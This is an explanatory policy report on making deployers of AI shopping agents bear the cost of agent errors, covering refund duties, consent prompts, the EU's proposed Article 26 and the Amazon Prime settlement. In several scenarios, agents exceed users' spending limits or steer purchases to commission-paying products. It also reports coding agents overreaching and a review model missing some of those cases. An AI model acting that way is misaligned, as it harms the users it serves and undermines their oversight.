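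UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported more scam claims in 2025, but this does not necessarily contradict the evaluation. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably involved payments made before the duty began. This delay also makes it too early to tell whether investment scams have become less common.

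### Did the duty cause the fall?

The duty applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and looked at differences between firms instead. Before the duty, the firms that received scam payments generally refunded nothing, so paying half was a new cost for all of them. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams reduced those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates reduced them by 23% at most, and some didn't reduce them at all.

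This pattern is what one would expect if the duty worked, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose. But some of it could have appeared without the duty, because firms often do better the year after an unusually bad one, and firms with weak controls have the easiest improvements to make.

Interviews with the firms provide some further support. One firm outside the voluntary code said the duty had prompted its chief executive to review its fraud controls and was "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added machine-learning checks and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. A firm that already refunded most victims said the duty had sped up some of its plans but hadn't fundamentally changed them.

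The firms' costs also suggest that higher refunds made fraud prevention worth paying for. Payment firms spent an extra £31 million to £42 million a year on prevention. If this spending caused the whole £73 million fall, it saved them about £47 million in refunds at the new rate of 65%. At the 17% rate of firms outside the code, it would have saved only £12 million, less than it cost.

The PSR also began publishing large banks' records on scams in October 2023. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with each other, but Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. Publishing buying agents' error rates might therefore do little on its own, although shoppers may switch apps more readily than bank accounts.

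Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses on transfers abroad rose by £39 million a year, and most people interviewed for the evaluation believed criminals were adapting. After subtracting the firms' extra costs, the estimated net benefit is £17 million to £29 million a year. If the duty caused the whole rise in losses on transfers abroad, and scams that victims haven't yet reported fell as much as the others, the estimate ranges from a net loss of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million a year.

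If a refund duty covered only cards, deployers could similarly avoid it by steering users toward stablecoins. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the British policy for December 2026.

### Do refunds make people careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence for the common worry that people who expect a refund will take fewer precautions. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the victim hadn't taken enough care.

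That figure is a poor measure of carelessness, however. Firms said the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it.

More importantly, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the duty existed. People are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. But a card company that advertises protection against agents' errors wants its customers to know about it, so the British result may not apply to buying agents.

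The £100 deduction leaves victims a reason to be careful, but it would be far too large for everyday shopping. It would wipe out the refund on a $30 grocery order, so nobody would claim. A deployer would then keep its commission on nearly all its small errors.

### Refunds on request and automatic refunds

Even a generous refund duty costs a company little if few customers claim. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 American class-action settlements, in which one lawsuit covers many customers. In most of them, people had to submit a claim to receive money. The median claim rate was 9% of the people notified, and the average weighted by case size was 4%.

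On average, about 10% of people claimed when lawyers or administrators mailed them a full notice with a form, compared with 6% for postcards and 3% for email. Larger payments didn't attract significantly more claims. In an online experiment in the same study, fewer than half of the participants who read a sample email understood that it was about a settlement or refund, and only about 40% knew how to get the money.

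These rates don't correspond exactly to the model's claim rate, because some people who received a notice weren't owed anything. Companies that send full notices may also have better customer records. But the rates are low enough to affect whether a deployer profits from errors. In the grocery example, the deployer breaks even at a claim rate of 10%. It would earn 30 cents per error at 9% and $2.10 at 3%.

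When the FTC knows who lost money and how much, it usually mails refund checks without asking for a claim. Recipients cashed 72% of these checks in the year to June 2017 and 67% in the following year (FTC, 2018). When people have to apply, the agency generally hears from only 5% to 20% of those who might be eligible. It asks for claims mainly when its customer lists are poor, so the need to apply doesn't explain the whole gap between the cashing and claim rates. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group, concluded that settlements should pay people without requiring claims whenever possible.

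Amazon's court-ordered refunds for children's in-app purchases drew a similarly low response. Eligible customers should have received an email from Amazon and could apply online until May 28, 2018, according to the FTC (2017). From July 2017 through June 2018, Amazon refunded $3,672,665, or about 5% of the $70 million in eligible charges, according to FTC figures.

The final share was probably higher, because the program opened in late May 2017 and the figure leaves out the first few weeks. Parents had also approved some of the purchases. If only 20% of the $70 million was unauthorized, that year's refunds covered about a quarter of the unauthorized amount. Even so, Amazon paid about a seventh of the $26.5 million lump sum the judge had rejected.

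A deployer that compared its agent's orders with users' instructions could often pay refunds without waiting for claims. A user whose agent spent $160 despite a $100 limit would then get her money back even if she never checked her statement.

Automatic refunds would work only for errors that such a comparison can find. They wouldn't help a user whose agent stayed under her limit but picked the shoes that paid a commission. A deployer that had to refund every error it found would also have a reason to search less thoroughly, so an independent party would need to check a sample of its orders.

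### When the customer may keep the goods

Since 1970, American law has let people treat unordered goods they receive in the mail as a gift. The sender can't demand payment or the return of the goods, so it loses both the goods and the sale.

Suppose a retailer's own agent orders a $30 kettle that the user didn't want, and the kettle cost the retailer $20. If the user says nothing, the retailer earns $10. If she returns the kettle for a refund and the retailer can resell it as new, the retailer breaks even. If she gets a refund and keeps the kettle, the retailer loses $20. The table shows the retailer's average gain per error at two claim rates, the median from the class actions and the share of FTC checks that people cashed.

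| Refund | 9% get a refund | 67% get a refund |
|---|---|---|
| User returns the kettle | +$9.10 | +$3.30 |
| User keeps the kettle | +$7.30 | −$10.10 |

Letting users keep the goods therefore makes errors unprofitable only if enough users also get refunds. This problem doesn't arise under the 1970 law when a company mails goods first and bills later, because a recipient who ignores the bill pays nothing. But a buying agent usually charges a stored card before the goods arrive, so a user who does nothing has already paid.

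The law probably doesn't cover most agents' errors, because the shop received an order. Extending it to those errors would punish the shop for the deployer's mistake unless the same company ran both. It would also have little effect on sellers of virtual goods, since a game company loses almost nothing when a child keeps an unwanted costume. And users would have more to gain from false claims if they could keep both the goods and the money.

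### American Express's cover for agents' errors

Some companies may accept the loss voluntarily. In April 2026, American Express announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). The announcement called it an industry first, but the company's *The next generation of commerce* still describes it as a future offering.

The published terms cover credit cards that American Express issues in the United States. The agent must be registered and must send the company a record of the cardholder's request, which she must authenticate. If the purchase departs from that record, she must first try to return it where possible. American Express will then cover the full price and other reasonable costs. It may reject false claims and claims based on instructions it can't verify, such as a request for the "best" product or a "really nice" one.

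Suppose the record contains a $100 limit and the agent buys shoes for $160. If the shop accepts a return, it loses the sale, and American Express pays at most extra costs such as postage. If the shop refuses, American Express pays the $160. The published terms don't require the deployer to pay anything in either case, so it could still keep its $4.80 commission.

But American Express would have its own reasons to prevent errors. It has developed a system to verify the customer's intent before an agent completes a payment, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). American Express could decline a $160 charge against a $100 limit. Other errors, such as shoes in the wrong size, are harder to spot without knowing what is in the basket. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that merchants can share the basket to help settle disputes, but don't have to.

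The card company could also refuse to register agents that make too many mistakes. It has already warned customers that agents using their login details may lose access to their accounts (Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026)). That warning was about how agents sign in, not how well they shop, but it shows that a card company can block agents.

ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use American Express's tools for agents. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that the wallet has begun to reach ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who must still approve each basket. Their purchases have the card's usual protections. If a user approves a basket without noticing an extra item, American Express might decide that the agent bought what she had approved, even after the new cover begins.

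### Making the deployer pay

Britain's scam rules could be a model for making deployers pay without expecting users to sue them. The user's bank could refund her first and then recover the money from the deployer. A bank that had refunded 10,000 purchases of $160 each would have $1.6 million to recover.

American Express could require deployers by contract to repay the cost of their agents' errors as a condition of registration. A small deployer might have to agree, but a large one could refuse and direct its users to other cards. A law covering every payment method would be harder to avoid, but somebody would have to define an agent's error precisely enough for banks and deployers to apply the definition.

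The British rule splits the cost equally between two firms, which makes some sense for scams because one firm deals with the victim and the other with the criminal's account. In the shoe example, the deployer has both the limit and the price, so making the bank share the cost would mostly weaken the deployer's incentive. In the grocery example, halving the deployer's refund bill would raise its break-even claim rate from 10% to 20%.

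The shop also should not have to pay for the deployer's mistake. If it takes back the $160 shoes and can resell them for only $120, a deployer that bears the loss should pay the shop the $40 difference and the postage.

Banks might object to paying first, even if they could recover the money later. Critics of the British duty make a similar complaint, pointing out that 69% of scams by number, and 30% by value, start on online platforms that don't have to contribute. But payment firms found ways to stop some of those scams. Card companies could likewise block some errors by agents, although they couldn't make an agent better at understanding instructions.

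Full liability would be expensive for deployers that earn small commissions. Suppose a start-up's agent handles $100 million in purchases a year and the start-up earns a 3% commission, or $3 million. If 2% of the spending goes on errors and the start-up has to refund all of it, refunds would cost $2 million. Reducing errors to 0.2% would save $1.8 million, so the start-up would have a strong reason to improve the agent. If it couldn't do so quickly, it would need higher fees, insurance or more capital, and large competitors would find those costs easier to bear.

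### False claims and disputed instructions

Any refund duty attracts some dishonest claims. Anderson reported an estimate that customers' false claims about cash machines cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year. In Britain, firms rejected 0.5% of scam claims by value as false, according to Frontier Economics. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to reject them.

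In the earlier grocery example, false claims made up 45% of refunds, much more than in the British figure. This suggests that the example was too pessimistic, but the British figure includes only claims that firms could show were false. People who claim refunds for scams may also have to agree to a police report, which probably discourages lying. A shopper who keeps her groceries and falsely blames the agent takes less of a risk.

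A good record of the user's instructions would settle many of these disputes. If the record is missing, the American cash-machine rule suggests that the deployer should lose the dispute, because it controls the system and was in the best position to keep the evidence. Such a rule would give the deployer a reason to keep complete records, since it could otherwise benefit from losing them.

But the deployer helps create the record. Suppose the user asks for shoes for "about $100", the agent turns this into a limit of $200, and she approves the summary without noticing. A $160 purchase then matches the record but not her request. If the record also kept her original words, the error would be visible, although the deployer could argue that she had accepted the change.

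Someone also has to decide disputed claims. British payment firms judge claims that they may have to pay themselves, and the share of customers' reported losses that they refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across firms. Some of this variation came from poor data and from scams that the refund duty didn't cover, but firms also applied the exceptions differently. Victims can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body. Complaints were equivalent to 1% to 2% of claims at most firms, but 4% to 13% at four firms. A deployer that judged claims against its own agent would need similar outside review.

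Refund duties are harder to apply when instructions are vague. If a deployer is liable only for breaking explicit limits, it can reduce its refund bill by not asking users for limits. A rule could require the agent to ask for a maximum price, but if a user asks for "really nice" shoes, no record can settle whether the agent bought them. Allowing returns at the deployer's expense would avoid that dispute, but the deployer would then also pay for users who changed their minds.

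## Evidence on consent rules

A consent rule is meant to stop an error before the charge, so it doesn't depend on the user noticing the mistake and asking for a refund. But the company usually writes the consent request, and it often earns money when the user agrees. American banks, for example, have needed a customer's consent since 2010 to charge certain overdraft fees.

### The overdraft opt-in

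When a customer spends more than she has in her account, her bank can decline the payment, or cover it and charge an overdraft fee. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in 2014 that the median fee at the large banks it studied was $34. Most of the fees on debit card payments came from purchases of $24 or less, and most customers repaid the money within three days. Paying $34 to borrow $24 for three days is equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 17,000%. Few people would knowingly borrow on those terms, so many of these overdrafts look like loans taken out by accident.

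Many banks used to enroll customers in overdraft coverage automatically. The Federal Reserve then amended Regulation E so that a bank could charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases only if the customer had opted in. The change applied from July 2010 for new accounts and from August for existing ones. The bank had to describe the service in a separate notice and offer the same account terms to customers who said no. The rule didn't cover checks or recurring bills.

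The rule was strong on paper, because not responding counted as refusing and refusing cost nothing. In a 2013 study of several large banks, the CFPB found that about 16% of accounts had opted in by the end of 2011. But among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of 2010, the rate was about 45%. The rate among new customers also varied by bank, from less than one in ten at some to more than four in ten at others.

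The default therefore held for most customers, but they were mostly the ones who rarely overdrew and so needed its protection least. In later CFPB research, about 9% of accounts paid nearly 80% of all overdraft and returned-payment fees.

Some heavy users may have chosen well. A person whose card is declined at a gas station can lose a day's pay, and paying $34 may be cheaper than her alternatives. If most heavy users had made that calculation, the high opt-in rate would be a sign that the rule worked.

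Surveys suggest that many bank customers hadn't knowingly agreed to overdraft coverage. In a 2014 report by the Pew Charitable Trusts, more than half of the people who had overdrawn with a debit card didn't remember opting in. When the CFPB surveyed households that had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, 43% said the latest overdraft had surprised them, and only 22% had expected it. Their banks may have had a valid opt-in on file for many of these charges.

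### How banks got the yes

The law professor Lauren Willis explains the result in *When Nudges Fail* (2013). She argues that a company that loses money when customers keep a default, and has many ways to reach them, can make the default "slippery". It can remove every obstacle to leaving and frighten or confuse customers about what happens if they stay. A bank loses money when its customers keep the overdraft default, and it can reach them by mail, by phone, at the branch and on the cash machine's screen. Defaults are famous for being "sticky" mainly because of pension plans, where most workers stay enrolled if their employer enrolls them, but the employer has little reason to talk them out of it.

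The confusion shows up in a 2011 survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group that opposed the fees. Of the customers who had opted in, 60% said an important reason was to avoid a fee if the bank declined their debit card, though banks generally charge nothing for that. Nearly half said they had agreed partly to stop the bank's marketing messages.

In January 2017, the CFPB sued TCF National Bank. According to the complaint, TCF had estimated that the opt-in rule put about $182 million of its annual revenue at risk. By mid-2014, about 66% of its customers had opted in, more than three times the average rate at other banks. The CFPB alleged that branch staff asked new customers about overdrafts after a series of mandatory items, so that the question looked mandatory too, and that phone staff asked existing customers whether they wanted their card to keep working as it already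 did. TCF paid staff bonuses for signing people up.

A judge dismissed the claim that TCF had broken the opt-in rule but let claims of deceptive and abusive conduct go ahead. A company can thus give the required notice and collect the required signature while misleading the person who signs. TCF settled in 2018 for $25 million in refunds and $5 million in penalties, which together equaled about two months of the revenue it had feared losing.

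### What happened to the fees

The research firm Moebs Services estimated that overdraft revenue at American banks and credit unions fell about 15%, from $37.1 billion in 2009 to $31.6 billion in 2011. The opt-in rule probably caused part of this fall, as did a change at Bank of America. In 2010, instead of asking customers to opt in to overdraft fees on everyday debit card purchases, the bank began declining purchases that would overdraw an account. At its cash machines, it asked customers to accept the fee each time a withdrawal would overdraw their account. The fall also came during a weak economy, when people changed how they spent and borrowed.

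The CFPB estimated in 2017 that people who often tried to overdraw typically paid almost $450 more a year if they had opted in to overdraft coverage than similar customers who had not. Customers chose whether to opt in, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. Even a fraction of $450 per customer would cover many phone calls and bonuses aimed at getting people to opt in.

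A much larger drop came a decade later. Banks with more than $1 billion in assets reported about $12 billion in overdraft and related fees in 2019 and $7.7 billion in 2022, after several large banks had cut or abolished them. The opt-in rule hadn't changed, but the banks were facing public criticism, pressure from regulators and competition from online rivals that charged no such fees.

### Consent steps that worked better

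*Selling Subscriptions*, by the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, examines card payments to ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, she often has to enter the new details to keep a subscription, in effect consenting again. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. The economists estimated that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

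Some of these customers may have left because typing in a card number is a nuisance. But the seller couldn't control when the question came up, and customers had to act to continue.

Requests to track people online show a similar difference. In a 2020 experiment, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Websites design these banners themselves. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps, and it dictated the two answers users could choose from. Most American users refused. Apple sells advertising too, so it wasn't neutral, but it earned nothing when users agreed.

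The cookie and iPhone examples don't involve buying anything, and people may care less about tracking than about money. Still, people had a right to refuse in both of those cases and in the overdraft case, and their answers varied greatly depending on who had written the question.

### The order button and the Dash Button

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which has applied since June 2014, goes further by requiring online shops to label the final button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Just before the customer presses it, the shop must show her the main features of the goods and the total price. If the button doesn't meet the standard, the order doesn't bind her. Germany had introduced its own version in 2012 to stop websites from disguising paid subscriptions as free offers.

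Courts have read the rule strictly. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a man who had reserved hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German. He didn't turn up, and the hotel billed him €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, so a shop can't rely on explanations elsewhere on the page.

The remedy gives sellers a better incentive than the overdraft rule gave TCF. A seller that hides the obligation to pay risks losing the whole price of every order it takes that way. But the customer still has to know her rights and refuse to pay, so the claim rate matters here too.

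Amazon's Dash Button was hard to fit into this system. It was a small wireless device with no screen that a customer stuck to, say, her washing machine. She chose a detergent once in Amazon's app, and each press then ordered another pack. A consumer organization from North Rhine-Westphalia sued, and in January 2019 Munich's higher regional court ruled against Amazon. The button didn't carry the required words, and customers didn't see the price or product details immediately before ordering. The court also objected to terms that let Amazon change the price or the product after the customer had set up the button.

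Amazon replied that the ruling hindered innovation and kept customers from deciding for themselves how to shop. It had a point, because a customer who presses a detergent button wants detergent, and she could cancel the order on her phone. But she might have agreed to the price months earlier. Amazon stopped selling the buttons worldwide a few weeks later and said the ruling wasn't the reason.

A buying agent told to keep the fridge stocked reorders goods as a Dash Button does, but without the user pressing anything. The agent can read "order with obligation to pay" on the shop's website, but the warning doesn't help a user who never sees the page. Before the EU published its latest proposal, the legal scholar Christoph Busch argued that consumer law had to stop assuming that a human places every order. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarizes his recommendations,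 which include standard interfaces for agents to buy, cancel and withdraw from contracts, with confirmation and consent built in. The user would then have to consent through a prompt on their own screen.

### Do users read agents' prompts?

Most of the data on such prompts comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before it changes files or runs commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and it warned that people stop paying close attention after a while.

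A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were sensible. In the grocery example, 2% of orders are errors, so a careful user would approve 98% of them. An approval rate doesn't measure how many of the bad requests users catch, which is what would show whether they are careful.

There are other reasons to doubt that people read closely. In the 2026 study of user-written permission policies, participants who had asked to be consulted still approved many overreaching actions. In a 2012 study of Android phones by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants looked at the list of permissions when they installed an app. A grocery shopper would see about 49 correct orders for every wrong one, and so would get used to pressing yes.

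Many experienced users stop using approval prompts. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching works for a programmer who has the agent open in front of her, but it works less well for a shopper who doesn't learn about an order until it is delivered.

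Anthropic responded by having a second model review the agent's actions and block the risky ones. This review takes none of the user's time and doesn't become less careful with repetition, but it missed about 17% of a small set of real cases where the agent had overreached.

### Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which contains the first European rules written for agents that buy things. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts on their behalf. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, such software includes both a shop's own assistant and an independent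 agent that buys from many shops.

The first time she uses such an agent, the consumer would have to choose one of these settings:

- The agent asks her to confirm every contract.
- It asks about some contracts, according to criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
- It buys without asking.

She could change the setting whenever she liked. If she had chosen confirmation, the agent would have to show her the key information about the contract before she committed. Even if she gave the agent full autonomy, she would keep her ordinary consumer rights. The article does not cover financial services.

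Under one clause, if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she has told it never to ask. Legal 500 describes this as a duty of loyalty turned into a product specification, which makes autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". An agent funded by subscriptions could buy the $6 eggs on its own, but one that earns a commission on the $9.50 carton would have to tell her so and wait for her confirmation.

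The overdraft rule had no clause like this. A bank needed a customer's consent only once to charge every later fee, and it could ask when the customer was thinking about something else. The third setting in Article 26 also lets a user consent once to an unlimited number of charges. A deployer that earned more from autonomous orders could present this setting as the way to make the agent work properly, much as TCF allegedly did with its cards. But the user's consent wouldn't cover any purchase the deployer was paid for proposing.

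Other parts of the act would limit how a deployer could ask for consent. It would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and its blacklist includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that breaking the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Chargeflow notes that national law would still decide whether a purchase is valid, so a missing confirmation wouldn't necessarily cancel the order the way a badly labelled button does.

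The clause leaves some gaps. If a supermarket's own agent orders two cartons instead of one, nobody pays it for proposing the sale, but the supermarket keeps the margin on both. The recitals mention a merchant's preference for certain products as an example of a conflict, which might cover this case. A deployer that charges the user for each attempt also profits from errors, and the clause doesn't obviously apply to it.

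### Supporters and critics

Article 26 is only a proposal. As of mid-November 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it, and they will probably change the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

Most of the reaction so far has been about the rest of the act, which also deals with influencers, video games and addictive design. The consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, promised "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). The day before the act was published, the European consumer organization BEUC welcomed it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, without mentioning agents. Four legal scholars left open whether the act would protect people well when agents act for them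 (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026).

Business groups object to the burden. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, complains that consumer, data-protection and market-surveillance authorities would all oversee the rules on agents, and it expects inconsistent enforcement (Peters, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026). Retailers' associations want the EU to enforce its existing law before adding more (EUbusiness, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Overlapping authorities are a nuisance for start-ups, but the existing rules don't make a paid agent ask before each purchase, so enforcing them better wouldn't replace a consent rule.

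Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, makes the opposite complaint. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* objects that the act leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design, test and profit from. She is criticizing the act's treatment of addictive features, which companies would largely have to let users switch off. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made consent so tiresome that people blamed the law. She says she is leaving the rules on agents for another time.

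Her warning applies better to the agent's settings than to the conflict clause. A deployer could make confirmations slow and ugly until users switched to full autonomy, then say that users had chosen it. It would gain less by doing this to the confirmations required for paid purchases, because users couldn't switch those off and might abandon the order or the agent. The deployer would want to make those confirmations quick, perhaps too quick for anyone to read the disclosure.

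### Which purchases should need a yes?

Each time an agent asks for consent, the user has to do some of the work they wanted to delegate. Many people don't seem to mind this at present. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports on European research in which most consumers were comfortable with advice from AI but weren't ready to give an agent control of their money. Article 26 would add little for these consumers beyond the disclosure, since they would choose to confirm every purchase anyway. The trade-off matters more for people who do want to delegate.

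Suppose the grocery agent handles a million $30 orders a month and makes errors in 20,000. In 4,000, it exceeds the user's price limit. In 10,000, it buys the wrong item or quantity within the limit. In the other 6,000, it steers the order to a product that pays the deployer a commission and costs the user $3.50 more than an equally good one. The deployer earns a commission on 300,000 orders, including all the steered ones, and the other errors are equally common in orders with and without a commission. A prompt takes the user ten seconds, and users value their time at $20 an hour. As before, an unwanted order is worth nothing to the user.

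The table compares three rules, assuming that the prompt for paid purchases also shows the cheaper product and the ordinary prompt doesn't. The last two columns give users' monthly savings before subtracting the cost of their time.

| Rule | Prompts a month | Cost of users' time | Saved if users catch half the errors shown | Saved if they catch 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every purchase | 1,000,000 | $55,600 | $210,000 | $21,000 |
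| Spending limit enforced by software | None | None | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Confirm only where the deployer earns | 300,000 | $16,700 | $73,500 | $7,350 |

Requiring approval for every purchase is the best rule for attentive users, but it wastes inattentive users' time. It is worthwhile only if users catch at least 13% of the errors they see, and nobody has measured that share for shopping agents. The calculation also leaves out delay, which can be worse than the ten seconds spent on an approval. For example, a user in a meeting may not answer the prompt until the delivery slot has gone.

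The spending limit doesn't depend on attention, so it should probably come first. In the tests by Shimizu and colleagues, the models almost never bought an item above a stated limit, and software can block the exceptions. But a limit can't stop the agent from buying the wrong eggs for $8. Likewise, in PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a traveler who tells an agent to book a vacation for less than $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. The open standard described there halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

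Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for organizations that will deal with customers' agents, also recommends combining the two, with a spending cap and a fresh "are you sure?" before anything unusual or irreversible. For groceries, the agent might ask about a first order from an unknown shop but not about the usual milk. The user would see fewer prompts, and each would be more likely to concern a real mistake, so she would have a reason to keep reading them. But somebody has to decide what counts as unusual, and a deployer that earns from each sale would want a narrow definition.

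Confirming only paid purchases looks weakest in the table, partly because steering costs grocery shoppers so little. The 6,000 steered orders cost users $21,000 in total, barely more than the value of the time they spent on the prompts. A single sponsored flight booking could cost a traveler hundreds of dollars extra, so a ten-second prompt would be well worth her time.

The design of the prompt also matters. Article 26 would require the agent to disclose the payment, but a user who reads "we may earn a commission" doesn't learn that the same eggs cost $6 elsewhere. In Maier and colleagues' replication, a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated recommendations of sponsored flights, but the user had to ask for it. Requiring the confirmation screen to show the best unsponsored alternative next to the sponsored one would give users a comparison for every sponsored purchase without their having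 to ask.

The conflict clause could do more good by changing how deployers earn. If users dislike the prompts enough, a deployer will replace commissions with a subscription and no longer gain directly from mistaken orders. This pressure may be weak in the grocery example. At $3 an order, the deployer earns $900,000 a month in commissions. To replace that, it would have to charge each of its 200,000 users an extra $4.50 a month, and each would be spared only one or two prompts. Few people would pay $4.50 to save 15 seconds. The pressure would be stronger for an agent that makes dozens of small purchases a week, because its users would otherwise have to answer a prompt for each one.

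## Evidence on penalties

In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime, its delivery and streaming subscription, without clear consent and obstructed those who tried to cancel. The total included a $1 billion civil penalty, whereas Amazon had paid no penalty in the earlier case over children's in-app purchases.

### Joining Prime by mistake

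Amazon offered Prime to non-members during checkout. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) shows one page with a large orange button that read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". Pressing it enrolled the shopper in Prime, even if she never finished the order. To continue without joining, she had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Amazon charged new members' stored cards, in many cases after a free trial, and kept charging until they cancelled.

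Amazon employees called the online process for cancelling Prime "Iliad". Members had to confirm on three consecutive pages that they wanted to leave. The button on the first page read "Cancel My Benefits", but pressing it did not end the membership.

According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023), Amazon executives knew that people were joining Prime by accident. In June 2019, senior vice president Russell Grandinetti allegedly told subordinates not to address the problem unless they could do so without losing subscribers. In December 2020, other executives took part in a decision to reverse changes that would have helped prevent unwanted sign-ups. One internal memo gave the "shock" to business performance as the reason for not "clarifying" the enrollment process. Amazon judged the Prime team by its number of subscribers, including those who had joined by mistake.

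The FTC's lawyers told the jury that Amazon itself had estimated more than 35 million nonconsensual Prime enrollments over seven years. They also showed that Amazon had calculated how much revenue each new obstacle to cancelling brought in, according to *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025). If the FTC described the Prime records fairly, they show managers weighing a fix against the income they would lose, unlike the emails about children's purchases.

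Amazon denied wrongdoing. In a trial brief quoted in PBS's *A jury will look at whether Amazon tricked customers into joining Prime*, the company called occasional mistakes "inevitable" for such a popular program and said that a small percentage of customers had misunderstood. Several employees gave similar testimony. The case settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict.

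### What the judge decided before the trial

The main law in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. It covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance, such as subscriptions that renew automatically. The seller must disclose the important terms before taking billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

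On September 17, 2025, five days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement by taking shoppers' card details one page before showing them the terms of Prime. He left the jury to decide whether the terms were clear, customers had consented and cancelling was simple.

Amazon argued that it showed the terms and got consent to use the stored card at the same moment. Chun replied that the statute requires companies to show the terms "before" they get consent. He had explained earlier in the case that a company may offer to charge a card already on file, but only after the customer has seen the terms. A buying agent normally holds the user's card before it has found anything to buy, so whenever ROSCA applied, its deployer would also have to show the terms before asking to charge that card.

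### When Amazon changed its pages

In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon relabelled the first cancellation button "Continue to Cancel". American customers didn't get the new label until October 2022. In March 2023, again in response to regulators, Amazon cut the American cancellation process from three pages to two. The FTC sued three months later.

Amazon therefore had a working fix for at least nine months before giving it to Americans. This is better evidence than most that pressure from regulators changes conduct, because the company and the product were the same on both sides of the Atlantic. But Amazon made these changes more than two years before it agreed to pay anything, so they were at most a response to the threat of a penalty.

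The case over children's purchases suggests that refunds alone had little effect. In mid-2018, two years after Amazon lost that case, the executive then in charge of Prime, Neil Lindsay, declined changes that would have avoided unwanted sign-ups, according to the FTC. Different people ran the two products, and one company is a small sample, but losing a case about consent evidently didn't make Amazon careful about consent everywhere else.

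For ten years, the settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, the price and renewal terms on every sign-up page, and a cancellation process that isn't difficult or time-consuming. Amazon must also keep a copy of every enrollment and cancellation screen, along with complaints and refund requests. Neither Amazon nor the FTC has yet published a figure for how many people still join by accident.

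### Who received the refunds

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. The fund's administrators separated unwanted memberships from wanted ones by how often the member had used Prime's benefits. Someone who paid for a year and used it twice probably hadn't meant to join. This measure misses people who joined by accident and then received faster delivery without noticing why, and it includes some who wanted Prime but rarely shopped. It is still more convincing than the failed-password rate that the judge rejected in the children's case.

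In September 2026, the court approved a revised order that widened eligibility and removed the requirement to file claims. The table shows the main rounds of payments.

| Round | Who qualified | How they were paid | Maximum per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2025 | People who joined through a disputed page and used at most 3 benefits in any 12 months | Automatically | $51 |
| Claims from January to July 2026 | People who used at most 10 benefits and confirmed an unwanted sign-up or a failed cancellation | By claim | $51 |
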